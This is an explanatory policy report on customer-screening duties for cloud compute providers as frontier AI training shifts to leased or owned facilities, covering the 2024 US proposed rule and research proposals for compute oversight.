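# Cloud customer screening when frontier AI training moves to owned or specialized facilities

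## Who owns the building, the chips and the training run

Customer screening, which banks call "know your customer" or KYC, requires a business to establish who a customer is, and who owns that customer, before or while serving it. Governments and researchers have proposed the same duty for companies that rent out computing power, because training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of it. The US Commerce Department published the best-known proposal in January 2024. These proposals are designed for a provider that has machines and a customer who wants to use them. But some AI developers own their machines and others lease whole buildings, so the reach of a screening duty depends on who owns what at the training site.

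### What a training run needs

Frontier training is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It runs on accelerators, which are chips for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A large run uses many thousands of them at once for weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results over a very fast network, so developers have preferred to put them in one building. That preference is weakening. In *Data Centers 2026*, datacenterrichness describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus of the industry, and points to Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each of which spans more than one campus.

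Electricity is the other hard requirement. *Data centers*, a survey by the research institute Epoch AI, covers 99 AI data centers whose computing equipment can together draw 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. New sites cluster near large power lines and fiber networks in the American Midwest and South.

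A site of this kind can involve up to seven roles: a landowner; a building developer, who builds the shell, substation and cooling plant; a power supplier; a facility operator, who handles physical security and keeps the site running; the owner of the chips; a seller, who rents out their use; and the model developer, who writes the training code and starts the run.

One company can fill all seven roles, or unrelated companies can split them. Insider.gr's *Deal 35 δισ. δολαρίων για Anthropic και Lambda* reports, citing Bloomberg, that at one site in Texas, Hut 8 develops the project, the cloud company Lambda sells the computing for $35 billion, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it. The power supplier used to be the local utility almost by default, but that is changing too. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity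 at data centers that secure dedicated generation instead of relying on utilities alone.

### Six arrangements, from renting to owning

The table puts the common arrangements in order of shrinking outside involvement. It shows the usual division; individual contracts move the lines.

| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | What the contract covers | Who holds the usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale cloud | The cloud company | Computing time or reserved capacity | The cloud company meters chips, hours and traffic; the developer knows what the jobs are |
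| Dedicated cluster from a specialized AI cloud | The cloud company or its landlord | A fixed block of accelerators, for years | The cloud company sees the state and load of the machines; the developer often schedules the jobs |
| Build-to-suit lease | The building's owner or an operator | A building to the tenant's design | The operator sees power and cooling; whoever runs the servers sees the computing |
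| Colocation or wholesale lease | The landlord for the building, the tenant for its own space | Space, power and cooling | The landlord has the electricity meter and the door log; the tenant has the rest |
| Developer-owned chips in a leased building | The developer, with rights of entry for the landlord | Rent for the building, a purchase for the chips | The developer; the landlord may still read the meter |
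| Owned facility | The developer | Purchases of chips, construction and power | The developer; a utility sees the load if the site uses the grid |

Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest general-purpose clouds, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their frontier customers now buy on very different terms from a small firm that rents a server by the hour. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts Anthropic's minimum commitments at $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* lists Anthropic as the only user of Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

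A provider at this scale learns a good deal about its customer. Anthropic warns investors in its stock-market listing prospectus that its cloud suppliers, which compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. But suppliers mostly learn how much compute a customer uses, which is a poor guide to what the compute is for. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, finds that research and development took most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, while serving customers took less than a third by estimate. Even the research share is not all training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that in 2024 most of the research compute of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went to experiments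 rather than final runs. Forlini also reports that Anthropic has its own software layer for deciding which work goes to which chips at which supplier. Each supplier therefore sees only its own part of the work that Anthropic can see in full.

Specialized AI clouds are smaller companies, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, that mainly rent out accelerators. A frontier developer typically rents a whole cluster from them for years. ITPro's *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale* (2026) describes a six-year agreement, unconfirmed by either company, for 460 megawatts of Nvidia chips on a campus in West Virginia. Nscale bought the company behind the campus, and gas plants on the site will supply the power, so Nscale would fill almost every role except that of model developer. At the Texas site, Hut 8 and Lambda divide those roles. A regulator who approached the building's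 developer there would be dealing with a company whose direct customer may well not be the one that trains the model.

In a build-to-suit lease, a developer builds a data center to one tenant's specification and leases it to that tenant. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion program of this sort with the company Fluidstack in Texas and New York, with facilities "custom built for Anthropic". The funding can come from a third party. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the financial group Macquarie and the Singaporean state investor GIC will own and fund the buildings at a later group of US sites, while Anthropic pays rent.

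Knowing who designed a data center doesn't establish who controls it. In Milam County, Texas, the energy company SB Energy is to build and operate a campus to OpenAI's design, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. A later article, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, describes a Texas data center that the Japanese investor SoftBank would own and OpenAI would design and operate on a long lease. If both articles describe the same campus, they disagree about who would operate it, which is information a screening rule would require.

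Colocation is the older business of renting out space, power and cooling for servers that the tenant brings. When a tenant rents a whole hall or building, usually for years, the industry calls it a wholesale lease. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors lists among Anthropic's commitments a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus from TeraWulf, a company that began in bitcoin mining. The landlord doesn't need to log in to the tenant's machines, but it knows how much electricity they draw and who enters the building. Tenants sometimes take over part of the landlord's role. Citing the prospectus, Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic has guaranteed one colocation provider's power contract for up to $500 million.

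A developer that buys its own chips and puts them in a leased building no longer has a compute seller. Anthropic has come close to this with its Anthropic Direct program, under which it leases chips directly and houses them in dedicated facilities that others run. The first such facility opened in 2026, and the prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services, according to Global Data Center Hub. The arrangement differs from full ownership only in who holds title to the chips. A financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, capefearadvisors writes, and it carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Such a vehicle legally has a customer, but its interest is in the rent, and nothing in this kind of lease requires it to know what the chips compute.

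In the remaining case, the developer owns both the building and the accelerators and trains for itself. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), Meta's Prometheus site began as a conventional data center project in 2017, and Meta turned it over to frontier AI in early 2025, with power due to rise from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. Because Meta needed no new provider for the change, no provider had an occasion to ask about it.

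### What it means to screen a customer

When a company opens a bank account, the bank asks for its registration papers, the names of its owners and the purpose of the account, and checks the names against sanctions lists. It then monitors the company's payments and may have to report any that don't fit the stated business to the authorities. These checks work because the company needs something the bank can refuse and because every later payment passes through the bank's books, so they don't reach someone who keeps cash in a safe at home. Scholars of regulation call a private party in the bank's position a gatekeeper, meaning one that can block or reveal misconduct by withholding a good or service the wrongdoer needs.

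The case for treating clouds like banks is that they occupy a similar position. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that compute providers can secure AI systems and keep records for regulators, and that the law should require them to act as intermediaries. Lawfare presents the same idea as a way for governments to gain visibility, with cloud companies applying know-your-customer checks and monitoring large-scale use of compute.

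Renting out chips allows more lasting control over their use than selling them. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that export controls on a physical chip govern its first destination but give no direct control over where it goes next. A cloud company keeps the chip, so it can restrict access according to the customer's location or jurisdiction.

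In nearly all of the six arrangements, someone has a customer of some kind, such as a landlord's tenant or a chip maker's buyer. But the US proposal of January 2024 covers only sellers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which roughly means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. A landlord who supplies floor space and cooling does not obviously sell IaaS, and a company that trains on its own machines is not selling anything by doing so. Even a party that the law did cover could report only what it sees, which for most landlords is a name, a rent payment and an electricity bill.

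### Where the leading developers train in 2026

Some frontier AI developers rent their computing hardware, while others belong to companies that own it. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The other three are part of companies with their own fleets, and together they account for slightly more than half of the total. This is a rough measure because the estimates have wide ranges and include compute used to serve customers, and companies with fleets may also rent. Still, it suggests that a screening duty confined to cloud sales would have missed a large part of frontier compute even before any new shift toward ownership.

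OpenAI once planned to build its own data centers under the name Stargate, a venture with SoftBank and the software and cloud company Oracle. Tom's Hardware reports that by April 2026 OpenAI preferred to lease, and described Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists seven US sites, all for OpenAI's workloads. Under plans announced in 2025, SoftBank will own the hardware at two of them and Oracle at the other five. At least three of the seven will use on-site gas plants.

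Anthropic calls Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider", according to the Hindustan Times, but it also uses Google, Microsoft and a growing list of smaller suppliers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* describes dozens of contracts with former cryptocurrency miners, data center startups and chipmakers, and a search that included old coal plants and factories. The company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Global Data Center Hub notes that by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321 billion that had not yet begun. Anthropic is moving away from the ordinary cloud, but so far mostly by leasing, so another company is still party to the arrangement.

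Google trains on its own TPUs in its own data centers. Meta has the Prometheus data center, and Epoch AI expects a larger Meta site, Hyperion, to be among the leading sites at the start of 2028. xAI built its own data centers in Memphis and now belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

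SpaceX has since begun renting capacity to competitors. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion under contracts that run into 2029, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the coding-software company Cursor and Anthropic as the users of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newest site. SpaceX could screen Anthropic as a customer there, but no outside compute provider could screen SpaceXAI, because it trains on its own company's machines.

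## The US proposed rule of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, proposed two main duties for US cloud companies in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers would verify the identity of their foreign customers and report to the Department when a foreign person used their machines to train a large AI model. Neither duty would apply to American customers, so a US developer renting from Amazon or Microsoft would not appear in any training report. The government would therefore lose less information than people often assume if that developer moved its training to its own facility.

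### Two executive orders

The rule began as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2021). In a letter to Congress, the White House (2021) described the order as a further step to address the national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in April 2015.

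According to BIS, foreign hackers rent US servers under temporary registrations, carry out an attack and move to other servers before investigators can obtain the records. Some rent through foreign resellers, which may not know who their customers are. Order 13984 therefore told the Commerce Secretary to propose rules under which cloud companies would identify foreign account holders. The rules also had to let the Secretary restrict the accounts of foreign persons, or of whole countries, with a record of hacking from US servers.

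Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, extended the plan to AI. It added reporting on foreign training runs and required US providers to make their foreign resellers check customers too. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) placed this order under the same 2015 emergency.

The proposed rule covers only foreign customers because of these origins. Both orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents power over economic dealings in response to foreign threats. The 2015 emergency concerns cyber activity from outside the United States, so Order 13984 calls for checks on foreign persons only. People who commented on BIS's early plans in 2021 generally favored verifying the identity of every prospective customer, but a duty to report on American developers would probably have needed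 a different legal basis.

### Providers, customers and owners

The proposal defines infrastructure as a service (IaaS) broadly, as processing, storage, networks or "other fundamental computing resources". The definition includes free trials and "dedicated" products, in which one customer has the whole physical machine, so a frontier developer's private cluster at a cloud company is still IaaS. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted it to cover services such as content delivery networks and proxy servers, since attackers use them. Under the definition, the customer typically doesn't control the underlying hardware, which makes leased buildings hard to classify.

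A US IaaS provider is any US person that offers such a product. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. American companies that resell another provider's capacity also count as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of US providers do not.

The proposed rule defines a customer as a person or entity that contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. A company that trains on its own machines has no such contract, so it is not a customer.

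A foreign reseller is a foreign person that opens an account with a US provider to pass some or all of the capacity to a third party. The reseller may be the only company in the chain that deals with the final user.

BIS also wanted providers to identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. The 25 percent test works well for a small company with a few shareholders, but it may identify no one at a large AI laboratory, whose shares may be spread among funds, corporations and employees. Providers would then have to rely on the substantial control test, and BIS left the meaning of that term open and asked for comments on it.

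### How a provider would check identity

Each provider would write a customer identification program describing how it collects, verifies and stores information about its customers. BIS pointed out that other industries already have know-your-customer duties of this kind, according to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

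Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it will use the service
- for a company, the country under whose laws it exists and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer reaches or manages the account, with the date and time of each access

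The provider would then verify the identity of the customer and its foreign beneficial owners, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. BIS left the choice of method to each company and decided against requiring national identification numbers, a requirement it considered unnecessary and too burdensome. The provider would have to specify in its program when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if verification failed. It would also have to keep records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

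The proposal is unclear about how much data a provider would collect from American customers. In the introduction, BIS says that every program must gather the basic data from all prospective customers, but the draft regulation requires the full list only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. From everyone else, the provider needs only enough information to decide whether the customer and its owners are US persons. If they all are, the rule no longer applies to the account. Under the draft regulation's wording, the provider might therefore record little more about an American developer than that it is American.

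Providers would certify their programs to the Department every year. The certification would include the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts whose holders the provider could not identify. It would also describe the tools the provider uses to detect large training runs. A provider could be exempt from the identity checks if it set up an approved program against abuse of its services, but it would still have to file the training reports.

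The Secretary would also gain two "special measures." One would prohibit or put conditions on accounts held by persons in a given foreign country, and the other would do the same for a particular foreign person. Either would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. Both would require evidence of hacking, so training a powerful model would not be enough. The country would need to have a significant number of people who used or sold US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or the person would need to have a pattern of doing so.

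### The report on training a large model

The training report is the part of the rule that matters most for frontier AI. A provider would have to file one whenever it knew of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that led, or might lead, to a training run for a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity."

The definition of that phrase starts from the "dual-use foundation model" of Order 14110, a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The model must also be able to help with some part of a cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities or choosing targets. A model would count if it met technical conditions that the Department was to publish separately and update as technology changed, so in practice providers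 would not have to judge any of this themselves. BIS suggested that the conditions might include a threshold for training compute, but the proposal gave no number. Even under a final rule, providers could not have told which runs to report until the Department published the conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave four examples of transactions that a provider would have to report. In one, a foreign company agrees to train a qualifying model on a US provider's machines. In another, a US company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in credits for its own computing services, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In the third, a job becomes reportable midway because new insights during training suggest that the model will be more capable than the parties expected. In the last, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on machines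 in someone else's building, and the company doing the training would have to report it.

The last two examples do not fit well with the rest of the proposal. The duty to report applies to IaaS providers, which let customers run their own software, whereas a company that trains a model to order may sell only the finished model. BIS evidently wanted the rule to cover such arrangements, but its definition of IaaS might have excluded them.

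The provider would have 15 days to file. The report would identify the customer in much the same detail as the identity check, and would then describe the run:

- the estimated number of computational operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including which model of accelerator the customer uses
- the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, including any unauthorized access to weights or source code in the previous four years

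This is far more than a cloud company learns from metering chips and hours. Much of it would have to come from the customer.

The duty to report depended on the provider's knowledge, a term BIS defined as export-control law does. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly likely, and a provider that deliberately avoids learning the facts can still be treated as having it. A company that rented tens of thousands of accelerators to one foreign laboratory for months would struggle to claim it didn't know. A laboratory that divided its work among several providers would be harder to notice, because each provider would report only its own transactions and the reporting section didn't require anyone to add them up.

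Filing a report would not stop the training run. The Department could ask follow-up questions and, after assessing a provider's compliance, recommend measures against the risk that a foreign customer would train such a model on the provider's machines. It could also review the transaction under separate powers over information technology deals with foreign parties. The maximum civil fine for breaking the rule would be at least $250,000, or twice the value of the transaction if that was greater. Willful violations could bring criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

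### Three customers

When a US laboratory with American owners rents a large cluster from a hyperscaler, the rule requires the hyperscaler only to ask who the laboratory and its beneficial owners are and take reasonable steps to confirm that they are US persons. The laboratory can then train a model of any size without triggering a report under the rule. Asking who the customer is becomes a formality when the contract is worth tens of billions of dollars, since no supplier signs such a contract without already knowing.

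If the laboratory later moves the same run to its own building, the Department loses no reports, because it never received any. Investigators lose a possible source of evidence, because a court could order a cloud company to hand over its usage records, whereas a developer that owns its machines is the only holder of such records. But that loss would occur with or without the proposed rule. The same reasoning applies to nearly all frontier developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI are American companies or belong to one.

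The exemption for American customers has exceptions. If a foreign individual acquired a quarter of a US laboratory, its cloud provider would have to verify that person's identity. The provider might also have to file the training report, since the draft form has a space for the "foreign beneficial owner of the customer," although the duty to report covers only transactions by, for or on behalf of a foreign person. A provider could also have to report if a US laboratory rented its machines to train a model for a foreign client.

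A laboratory in France that rents directly from a US provider would go through the whole procedure. The provider would verify the identities of the laboratory and its foreign beneficial owners before opening the account, and log the IP addresses from which the laboratory's staff connect. Once the provider knew that a planned training run met the technical conditions, it would have 15 days to report the laboratory's identity, the size and dates of the run, and the laboratory's security arrangements.

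In this case, the Department would lose a great deal of information if the laboratory bought accelerators and installed them in its own building near Paris. The training reports would stop, and after two years the provider could delete the identity file. The same would happen if the laboratory rented from a European cloud company, or perhaps from the European subsidiary of an American one, since BIS had excluded foreign subsidiaries from its definition of a provider. However, a subsidiary that obtained its capacity through an account with its American parent would presumably still count as a foreign reseller.

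The third customer is the same French laboratory, this time renting from a company in Singapore that rents from a US provider. The US provider may know only the Singaporean company, so BIS proposed making the provider responsible for its reseller. The reseller would need its own identification program, meeting much the same standard. The US provider would certify that program to the Department every year and provide a copy within ten days of a request. The reseller would verify the French laboratory and report a qualifying run to the provider within 15 days, and the provider would report it to the Department within 30 days of the transaction.

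This chain depends on the reseller's honesty. If the provider found evidence that the reseller wasn't filing training reports, it would ask for an explanation and proof of correction, then suspend service if the failure continued. A reseller that failed to fix its identity checks would lose its account within 30 days. The provider could still see how much capacity the reseller was using, and very heavy use by a small reseller might prompt questions. If the reseller bought its own accelerators instead of renting from US providers, the rule would no longer cover it or its customers.

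### Comments and costs

BIS received 21 comments on its September 2021 advance notice and answered them by topic in the proposal, without identifying who made which point. The comments predate the AI order by two years, so they concern identity checks and special measures, not training reports.

Several commenters argued that the rule should exclude the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, and BIS agreed. Some commenters wanted the broadest possible definition of a provider, while others worried that the rule would cover companies that sell finished software or development platforms but no raw computing. BIS kept the definition broad but limited it to services that let customers run their own software. It also accepted the request to let companies tailor their checks to their own risks.

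BIS gave weaker answers to other objections. Some commenters thought that skilled attackers would evade identity checks. BIS didn't directly rebut this, and its reliance on each provider's "reasonable belief" leaves the problem largely unsolved. On privacy laws, including Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, it said only that it had tried to keep the rule consistent with them, either because they don't protect the data in question or because an exemption applies. Commenters also disagreed about exemptions from the rule itself. Many hoped that following best practices would spare them the cost of compliance, while others thought that any exemption would defeat the rule's purpose. BIS sided with the first group, but would require companies to apply for an exemption.

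Commenters said that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to cloud companies outside the United States. BIS responded by requiring the Secretary to consider the competitive harm to US providers before choosing a measure. Its summary of the comments includes no similar concern about customers buying their own machines. In 2021, when the rule was still aimed at hackers with short-lived accounts, there was little reason to raise that concern.

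The comment period on the full proposal, including the training reports, closed on 29 April 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, filed a 12-page comment that day. US agencies normally answer such comments when they issue a final rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that compliance would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million in total. The range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. For the low estimate, it counted about 25 cloud providers. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though it acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell cloud services. BIS estimated that each identity check and each training report would take about 20 minutes. That seems optimistic for the training report, which covers the size of the run and four years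 of security incidents. BIS said it lacked the data to estimate the rule's benefits in dollars.

Even the high figure is small for the companies that matter to frontier training. It covers more than 1,800 firms, and a single contract between a developer and a cloud company can now be worth tens of billions of dollars. The reporting burden would have given developers little reason to leave the cloud.

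### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The AI half of the proposal lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Order 13984, from his first term, remains in effect. Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a presidential notice dated 24 March, extends the underlying emergency for another year, lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under it, and records that Order 14110 was revoked.

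| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | That order in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US providers identify their direct foreign customers | 13984 | Still stands |
| The Secretary restricts accounts with links to hacking | 13984 | Still stands |
| US providers make foreign resellers identify their customers | 14110 | Revoked |
| US providers and foreign resellers report foreign training runs | 14110 | Revoked |

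Order 13984 calls for procedures to identify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of cloud services, so the Department might argue that it can still require checks on a reseller's customers. It would have a harder time justifying the training reports under that order. The draft regulation lists Order 13984 but not Order 14110 among its legal authorities, yet BIS explained the training reports throughout as an implementation of Order 14110. Order 13984 deals with identity, record-keeping and access to accounts, and does not call for reports on what a customer computes.

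Of the three customers, a final rule based only on Order 13984 would still exempt the American laboratory. The US provider would have to identify the French laboratory that rents directly, but would not have to report its training runs to the Department. The provider would also have to identify the Singaporean reseller, but the laboratory renting through it might stay unknown.

No such final rule appears to be close. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) covers activity the Department expected between November 2025 and October 2026. The government-wide agenda went online on 3 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register on 14 August, according to LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In the Department's accompanying *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, BIS lists its three most important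 planned actions as a new framework for AI export controls, a process for copper tariffs, and looser export controls on drones. The statement also describes the five sets of regulations that BIS already administers, but does not mention identity checks by cloud companies among BIS's duties.

This is good evidence that the rule is neither in force nor a priority. It doesn't show that BIS has formally withdrawn the rule, because the statement covers only the most important actions. The Department could still finalize the identity checks under Order 13984. A president could also bring back the training reports with a new order under the same emergency, though that order would presumably again apply only to foreign persons.

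## The research proposals to screen every large compute customer

The 2024 rule would have exempted nearly every frontier developer because nearly all of them are American. Egan and Heim (2023) had already recommended, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, that US cloud companies check any customer, American or foreign, whose compute use exceeds a set amount. In 2024, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, described what else a provider could do for regulators. Egan and Heim thought it impractical for most AI developers to build and maintain their own data centers, so they expected developers to get their compute through a provider.

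### A threshold that moves

The scheme measures a customer by the total number of operations its rented chips perform. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at anyone's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at roughly the compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached it. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They could lower it if better algorithms produced more capable models from the same compute, or raise it if defenses against misuse improved.

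Providers would usually know in advance that a customer was going to cross the threshold, because customers negotiate with a sales team before renting thousands of scarce chips. For the remaining cases, Egan and Heim proposed that providers track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since frontier developers use far more compute than everyone else.

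The checks resemble those that banks run on riskier clients. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, a general statement of what the compute is for, and details of anyone the customer sublets it to. It would verify these against government registries and keep the records. It would also watch for changes, such as when a customer that said it would only run finished models appears to be training one.

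Most of this information would stay with the provider. The government would receive reports only on customers that fit a "high-risk" profile. The criteria might include being on a sanctions or export-control list, having unclear sources of money, having strong links to a country of concern, or requesting significantly more compute than developers typically use for the best current models. An American laboratory that rented chips for a record-size run would meet the last criterion, so the government could learn about the run before it began.

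Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Department of Commerce to run the scheme, with powers to investigate and fine providers. They had in mind the history of bank reporting rules, which US regulators did not enforce from 1972 to 1985 and few banks followed until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. The United States would also persuade allies with many data centers to adopt matching rules, and could withhold American chips from countries that refused. Eventually, it would help found a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering.

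### What else a provider could do

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Providers already perform parts of the first two. They guard their buildings and run firewalls, which is probably enough to stop opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not government hackers. They also keep usage records for billing and maintenance, which investigators could use to trace a harmful model back to its developer.

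Verification means comparing a customer's claims with what the machines are doing. If the law required developers to notify the government of large training runs, a provider could ask for proof of notification before providing the chips. During the run, it could monitor power draw and traffic between the chips. A frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load and exchanges little data with the outside world, whereas a model that serves users continually exchanges data with them.

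Software can detect such patterns to some extent. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues describe, classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers generated most of the workloads in such studies themselves, and a 5 percent error rate may be too high if every false alarm goes to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who deliberately disguise their work.

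A provider can't currently check which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues consider such access unacceptable. They hope that confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

Enforcement is technically simple, since the provider can limit or shut off a customer's access, but it is legally difficult. No US authority required a provider to stop a training run because the model might be dangerous, and the emergency powers behind the 2024 rule apply only to dealings with foreigners. Heim and colleagues concluded that the full scheme would probably need new legislation.

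### What 10²⁶ operations look like on a bill

Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done by multiplying four numbers:

operations = number of chips × seconds in use × peak operations per second × utilization

Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days to reach the threshold, at 34 percent utilization (the share of a chip's theoretical peak performance achieved in practice). Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the customer would be billed for about 130 million chip-hours.

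This estimate implies a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is conservative because the peak usually quoted for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic is closer to 1,000 trillion. At the higher speed, about 82 million chip-hours would be enough. The table shows how long different clusters would need at each peak speed, assuming 34 percent utilization.

| H100 chips | Days at a peak of 630 trillion | Days at a peak of 1,000 trillion |
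|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 540 | 340 |
| 60,000 | 90 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 54 | 34 |
| 500,000 | 11 | 7 |

Any provider would notice an order of this size. The invoice lists the chip type, the number of chips and the hours, and the provider can assume a typical utilization if it doesn't measure the real one.

But the invoice doesn't show what the compute was for. Egan and Heim note that even when all of the work goes into developing a single model, the total can be two to four times the compute of the actual training run. A customer billed for 10²⁶ operations may have used only a quarter to a half of them to train the model.

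Billing data has also become less informative as developers have grown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 1.74 million H100 equivalents, which would use 130 million chip-hours in about three days. A regulator would learn very little from hearing that such a customer had passed 10²⁶ operations, and a provider would need the data on power and network traffic to report anything more.

### Is a cloud company a good gatekeeper?

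Lawyers discussed how to make businesses police their customers long before cloud computing. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined when the law should hold gatekeepers, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud, liable for failing to act. Under Kraakman's conditions, liability suits cases where the misconduct is serious, penalties alone do not deter it, and gatekeepers have too little incentive of their own to intervene. The law must also be able to make gatekeepers detect misconduct at a reasonable cost and act reliably.

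Penalties do little to deter a foreign military that rents American chips through a front company, because it is largely beyond the reach of American courts. An American laboratory has known executives and assets, so the government could fine it directly for breaking a rule. The argument for using cloud providers as gatekeepers is therefore weaker for the domestic customers that the researchers wanted to add, unless the possible harm is so great that no fine could match it. Training a very large model is also not misconduct in itself, and screening works best alongside some other rule that the customer might break. The reporting duty that Heim and colleagues wanted providers to help verify was such a rule, but it rested on Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked.

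The condition that private incentives be weak is easily met. A cloud company has a strong incentive to find out whether a customer can pay, but much less incentive to ask whether the customer's next model will be dangerous. One developer has committed to spending more than $100 billion with a single supplier, so turning that developer away would be extremely expensive for the supplier.

A provider can easily detect how much compute a customer uses. It is harder to find out whether the customer is training a model, and the provider can't really tell whether that model is dangerous.

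Reliability is the hardest condition to meet. According to Laidlaw's *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* (2010), gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. But a cloud company that has invested in an AI developer benefits when the developer progresses quickly. Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic, and warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. At Google, the cloud provider and the developer belong to the same company. Even an honest cloud company can't stop a developer that has bought its own chips.

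### Developers that own their machines

Both proposals recognize this problem. Egan and Heim suggested that the scheme might also cover in-house compute above the threshold, with large technology companies monitoring and recording their own use. They left the details to further research and thought this extension would probably need a new executive order, which would be hard to base on the emergency powers behind the 2024 rule.

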